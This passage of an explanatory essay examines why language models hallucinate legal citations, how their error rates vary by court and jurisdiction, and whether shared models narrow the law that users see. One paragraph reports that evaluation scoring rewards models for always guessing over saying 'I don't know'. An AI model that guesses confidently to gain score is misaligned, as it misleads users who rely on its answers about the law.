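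Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical reason why rare facts lead to errors. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which a model cannot work out from a pattern. If many facts appear only once in the training data, many others probably do not appear at all, and a model has to guess them. For example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. With at least 99% probability, the error rate satisfies:

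$$\text{err} \geq \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here sr is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once, $|E_c|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to question $c$, and $N$ is the number of training examples. The last term, $\delta$, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training data. For birthdays, the second term is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. For a choice among 13 circuits, it is 2/12, or about 17 points. For a choice between "affirm" and "reverse", it is so large that the formula guarantees nothing.

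The theorem has little bearing on the case prominence results. It covers models before the later training that turns them into chatbots. The name and date of a case also often give clues to its court or author. Finally, the theorem concerns facts that appear once in the training data, while later opinions cite most prominent cases many times. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, found no statistical reason for the first stage of training to cause errors on facts that appear more than once, such as references to publications.

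Yet the models in the legal study got 64% to 95% of Supreme Court citations wrong. Many of those errors probably have another cause, such as the models being too small to retain everything they have seen. Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models answered far more questions correctly, even about very common facts.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why a model might guess a famous court instead of answering "I don't know". Most tests that developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model will therefore score higher if it always guesses than if it sometimes declines to answer.

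Training frequency is a plausible cause of the prominence effect, but nobody appears to have tested it on these cases. The D.C. Circuit's result is evidence against this explanation, unless that result comes from guessing. To test it directly, researchers would need a model with public training data, so that they could count how often each case appears in that data alongside the right answer.

### Los Angeles, London and Sydney

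Later evidence shows that errors also vary by place in other kinds of law. In *Place Matters*, Damian Curran and colleagues took 100 everyday legal problems from Reddit, covering housing, employment, family matters, and crime and traffic. They removed details that revealed the location, then set each problem in Los Angeles, London and Sydney in turn. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all versions from late 2024, had to answer the question, cite a specific provision and summarize it. The researchers asked each model every question ten times and kept the most common response. Two lawyers then compared the summaries with the actual laws.

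| Place | All hallucinations | Major hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

A minor hallucination could be a reference to the wrong subsection with an otherwise accurate summary. The differences between places were statistically significant for the three models together. For major hallucinations, they were also significant for each model separately, but for all hallucinations, Claude was the only individual model whose differences were significant at the 5% level.

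About a quarter of the time, Gemini responded that no written law applied, and these responses count as free of hallucination in the rates. Excluding them raises the rates to about 50%, 61% and 68%, in the same order.

This comparison is fairer than the circuit map because it uses the same problems in each place, while every circuit on the map had different cases. But it tests a different kind of knowledge, since only 1.4% of the responses cited case law and 88.5% cited statutes, codes or other written rules.

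Curran and colleagues suggest that larger jurisdictions generate more online text about their laws, but they did not test this. The Australian results fit that explanation. Responses that cited the national Fair Work Act were wrong 39% of the time, while all 32 that cited the New South Wales tenancy act were wrong. Population alone does not explain the order of the three cities, since England has more people than California. The way each place organizes its laws may also matter. The models cited only 37 different laws for Los Angeles, mostly a few large California codes, compared with 62 for Sydney and 78 for London, so they had fewer laws to learn for Los Angeles.

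## The argument that language models create a legal monoculture

Dahl and colleagues warn of a legal monoculture, in which people encounter a narrower range of law. If models are most accurate about prominent courts and famous precedents, users of many different products may keep receiving information from "only a limited subset of judicial sources".

In the January preprint, Dahl and colleagues wrote that models "suffer from" a kind of legal monoculture. In the journal version, they wrote more cautiously that "the risks of legal monoculture are real". The second wording fits the evidence better, because they measured how accurately models answer legal questions, not what lawyers, litigants or judges do with the answers.

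### From hiring to case law

In farming, a monoculture is a single crop grown over a wide area, so one disease can destroy the whole harvest. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use the word for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. They prove that this can make decisions worse overall, even if nothing unexpected happens and the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

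In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. A firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or use an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. A simplified example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that one candidate is outstanding and the many others are equally ordinary. Each firm's recruiters rank her first 60% of the time, independently of the other firm's, while the algorithm ranks her first 80% of the time. Any ranking that misses her puts her far down the list. The chance that one of the firms hires her is then:

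$$\text{both use recruiters: } 1 - 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.84 \qquad \text{both use the algorithm: } 0.80$$

The recruiters do better together because one firm can catch the candidate the other missed. But neither firm has a reason to keep using its recruiters. If both use recruiters, each firm has a 42% chance of hiring her. A firm that switches alone raises its own chance to 56% and cuts its rival's to 36%. The rival can then raise its chance to 40% by switching too, which leaves both firms slightly worse off than before either switched.

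Courts also benefit when people make different mistakes. If opposing lawyers research a question separately, one may find a precedent that the other missed, but if both ask the same model, they may both miss it.

The size of the loss depends on the setting. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

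In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2021) ask when an arbitrary decision by an algorithm wrongs the person it affects. They argue that arbitrariness can become a moral problem when the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, exclude the same person in many places. Arbitrariness in itself, they argue, is not usually a moral problem. Shared data matters for language models because competing companies train on much of the same public text.

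Both works deal with decisions about people, such as whom to hire. Dahl and colleagues borrow the word "monoculture" to describe a narrowing of the legal information that people receive, so the hiring theorem doesn't prove their claim. The theorem shows that shared mistakes can be harmful, but the legal argument also requires evidence that models' mistakes favor prominent sources.

### From wrong answers to narrower law

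The legal argument has four premises:

1. Models know prominent courts and cases better than obscure ones.
2. When a model lacks the right answer, it tends to give a prominent name.
3. Many legal tools use the same few foundation models (general models on which companies build other products) and inherit their biases.
4. Users rely on the answers.

The argument depends on the second premise. If a model invented a different judge or case each time it lacked the answer, it would confuse users, but it would not steer them toward the same few sources.

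Dahl and colleagues give the example of a model that is more accurate about California law than Wyoming law. Someone in Wyoming preparing a federal lawsuit without a lawyer might ask a chatbot for the leading precedent and get a well-known Ninth Circuit case from California. The chatbot's description of the case may be accurate, but Wyoming is in the Tenth Circuit, and the local judge has to follow that court's rulings. If a legal aid website and a local lawyer's drafting tool use the same model, they may well repeat the mistake. If it is repeated often enough, people in Wyoming could mistake the Ninth Circuit's rule for the national one.

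This example is hypothetical, since the study covered only federal courts and did not test either state's own law. It also shows how monoculture differs from hallucination, because a true statement about a Ninth Circuit case does not count as a hallucination even if the case has no authority where the user lives.

Dahl and colleagues conclude that generic models are especially risky for four groups of litigants:

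- people who file in lower courts or less prominent jurisdictions
- people who need more complex legal information
- people whose questions contain a mistaken premise
- people who are unsure how much to trust an answer

"Large Legal Fictions" argues that the risks are likely to be highest for people with few resources or no lawyer, who also have the most to gain from cheap legal help. It suggests that better user education might help with mistaken premises and misplaced trust, but that the other two problems are harder to solve. Only the problem of lower courts and less prominent jurisdictions is about monoculture, because the other three would pose similar risks even if a model performed equally badly on every court.

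As for the fourth premise, some users clearly rely on models without checking. Liu and colleagues identified more than 1,000 court filings with false citations of the kind that AI produces, and the share from people without lawyers has risen every year. Court filings can't show, however, how many other users catch the errors first.

In *Resisting the Echo Chamber*, a Slaw columnist warns about judges' growing reliance on language models and cites research suggesting that the models make writing and analysis more uniform. If judges cited the cases that models cite most often, their opinions would become training text for later models, which could then cite those cases even more. Nobody appears to have measured such a feedback loop.

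### The models' favorite justices

The clearest evidence for the second premise comes from asking models who wrote a given Supreme Court opinion. Dahl and colleagues compared how often each model named each justice with how many of the sampled opinions that justice had written. Each model named a few justices far too often.

The models favored different justices, however. Llama 2 favored Joseph Story, who wrote the famous *Amistad* opinion. PaLM 2 favored John McLean, whom Dahl and colleagues describe as better known for his dissents, including one in *Dred Scott*. They acknowledge that fame does not easily explain some of these preferences.

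This supports only part of the premise. The models did concentrate their guesses on a few names, but not always the most prominent ones. They also had different favorites, which fits several small monocultures better than a single one shared by all models. Products built on the same model would repeat its favorite, but someone who asked both Llama 2 and PaLM 2 might notice that they disagreed.

Naming the wrong justice also has a limited effect on a user's understanding of the law, because a Supreme Court opinion binds the same courts whether Story or McLean wrote it. Naming the wrong circuit is more serious, and the models named prominent courts too often as well.

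### Which cases models choose to cite

A larger gap in the study is that Dahl and colleagues chose the case they asked the model about in almost every task. A monoculture depends more on which cases a model brings up when a user describes a problem. One task came close to testing this by asking the model to name any case that a given opinion cited. The published results show how often the answers were wrong, but not whether the wrong answers were mostly famous cases.

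The drafting experiment by Liu and colleagues tested the choice of cases more directly. They gave the same 92 prompts to eight ChatGPT models, each of which had been the default for free users at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. They based the prompts on real court filings that contained false AI citations. One prompt requested an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation that a plaintiff be required to pay court fees. It described her income and debts and asked for relevant cases, but left the choice to the model.

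The GPT-3.5 models mostly chose landmark cases, with a median of more than 500 citations per case. The lowest median for a GPT-4o model was 105. Liu and colleagues plot the medians for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 but do not give the numbers. They describe the GPT-4o models' choices as the most diverse, so the move toward less famous cases apparently did not continue with GPT-5.

These results weaken the monoculture argument for newer models. The strong preference for landmark cases appeared in GPT-3.5, from the generation that Dahl and colleagues tested. GPT-4o chose less famous cases and also gave far fewer false citations. The error rate rose again with GPT-5.1, even though its choices were apparently no more obscure than GPT-4o's.

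Part of the drop in the median may be due to citation errors. Invented cases have no citation counts, so the median excludes them. If GPT-3.5 tended to invent citations when it tried to cite obscure cases, the remaining citations would skew toward famous ones. In the extreme case, where all the false citations (about a quarter of the total) were failed attempts to cite the most obscure cases, excluding them would move the median up to the 62.5th percentile of everything the model tried to cite. Few of GPT-4o's citations were excluded this way, so its median should be closer to the median of all the cases it tried to cite.

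The median also measures how famous the cases are, not how often different users receive the same ones. A model that gave every user the same little-known case would create a monoculture with a low median, while a model that cited hundreds of different landmark cases would have a high median despite the variety. To measure monoculture, researchers would have to count how often the same case appeared in answers to similar prompts and across different models.

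The experiment also doesn't include documents that lawyers wrote from the same facts, so it is unclear whether a median of 105 or 500 is unusually high. Lawyers who write a routine objection about court fees cite well-known cases too, because those cases set the standard.

Liu and colleagues point out that a wider choice of cases also has a drawback. Less famous cases are harder to check, and newer models cite more cases per document.

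### Whether search removes the bias

A model with access to a legal database can look up a Wyoming case it doesn't remember. If search works well, products built on the same model need not share the gaps in its knowledge of case law, and the third premise fails.

*Hallucination-Free*, a study of commercial legal research tools, offers a partial test. It used 202 questions in spring 2024, including 70 about a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law over time. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, made fewer errors than GPT-4 without a database. Hallucination rates were slightly higher on those 70 questions, but they were also high on general ones.

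One cause of error the authors identified was inapplicable authority, meaning a source from the wrong jurisdiction or court, a source about the wrong statute, or an overruled case. It contributed to 38% of hallucinations in Lexis+ AI, 34% in Ask Practical Law AI and 23% in Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. The authors also suggest how a model's bias could persist even when the model retrieves documents. If it has seen far more text about a general rule than about a local exception, it may repeat the general rule even when the retrieved document states the exception.

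However, in some of the published errors, the tool gave too much authority to a lower court, which is the opposite of what the monoculture argument predicts. Westlaw's tool stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on a question of federal law, which is impossible. Lexis+ AI described a question as unsettled in the Eleventh Circuit because it gave weight to older lower-court rulings that conflicted with the circuit's own recent decision. These examples suggest confusion about how courts relate to each other rather than a consistent preference for prominent ones.

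Evidence from outside law suggests that search helps some models and harms others. Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker (2026), in *LOCALBENCH*, wrote or collected 14,782 questions about 526 US counties, using census data, local news and Reddit. They tested two models with and without web search:

| Model | Questions without numerical answers, before and after adding search | Questions with numerical answers, before and after adding search |
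|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% → 35.6% correct | 6.2% → 15.5% correct |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% → 56.8% correct | 12.8% → 12.8% correct |

With search, GPT-4.1 answered 92.9% of the non-numerical questions, and only about 38% of those answers were correct, so the unanswered questions don't explain its decline. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 4.3 percentage points. Gao and colleagues report a gain of 13.6 points for Gemini, but that figure matches a comparison with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

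The monoculture argument depends on whether search narrowed the gap between well-known and obscure counties, which these averages do not show. The models also date from 2025, and there appears to be no comparable legal test of late-2026 models.

A search can only find cases that are in its database. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 distinct citations from federal appeals briefs and could not find 2,854 of them, about 10%, on CourtListener, a large free database of US opinions. Most of the missing citations used numbers from Westlaw or LexisNexis, which charge for access. The federal courts' own system charges by the page. Free databases also lack official page numbers and do not show whether a case is still good law.

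These gaps can create a new bias against obscure cases. Liu and colleagues gave several models search tools and asked them to find false citations. The test included 129 correct citations that were missing from CourtListener. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, wrongly flagged 65.9% of them as false, while GPT-5 flagged 24.0%. GPT-5 did better partly because it looked elsewhere, confirming one district court decision through a document in a civil rights archive and another through a government website. A lawyer who trusted a weaker checker might remove a real but little-known case and keep a famous one.

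CanLII, Canada's free legal database, covers courts in every Canadian jurisdiction and is generally complete for decisions after 2001. But Liu, Stammbach and Henderson note in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that it does not allow automated searches by AI agents.

### Binding precedent and older research tools

If models favor prominent law, some of that preference is reasonable. A model that can learn only some case law should probably learn Supreme Court cases first, since every lower court has to follow them. Dahl and colleagues partly accept this, despite their concern for litigants in the district courts.

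This defense works for the differences between court levels, but it can't justify favoring one circuit over another, because a Ninth Circuit ruling has no more authority in Wyoming than a First Circuit ruling does. The evidence for a bias between circuits is weak, though, because the differences were small and guessing could have produced much of the pattern.

The results on case prominence give the monoculture argument better support. The models were clearly less accurate about obscure cases, yet an obscure Supreme Court case that is still good law binds lower courts as much as a famous one. Some preference for prominent cases makes sense, since lawyers need much-cited cases more often. The danger is that a model will offer a famous case that doesn't decide the question when a little-known case does.

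A commentator in Thomson Reuters' *The AI Monoculture Trap* argues that models trained on mostly the same data will push lawyers toward the same results, but accepts that this may be harmless for routine commercial contracts. Case law is different because lawyers often need a rule that applies only in one place or to unusual facts.

Lawyers also had no neutral view of case law before language models. Publishers' editors sorted cases into printed digests by topic, and search engines later ranked them. *Hallucination-Free* notes that Westlaw and LexisNexis have historically held a virtual duopoly over legal research. A fair test would therefore compare language models with these older tools, not with perfect knowledge of the law.

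A search engine returns a list of cases with their courts and dates, and the lawyer chooses among them, whereas a chatbot can give a single answer that hides the choice. A lawyer who used to compare 20 search results may see less of the law after switching to a chatbot. But a chatbot may let someone who could never afford Westlaw find law they couldn't reach before, provided that the rule it gives applies in their court.
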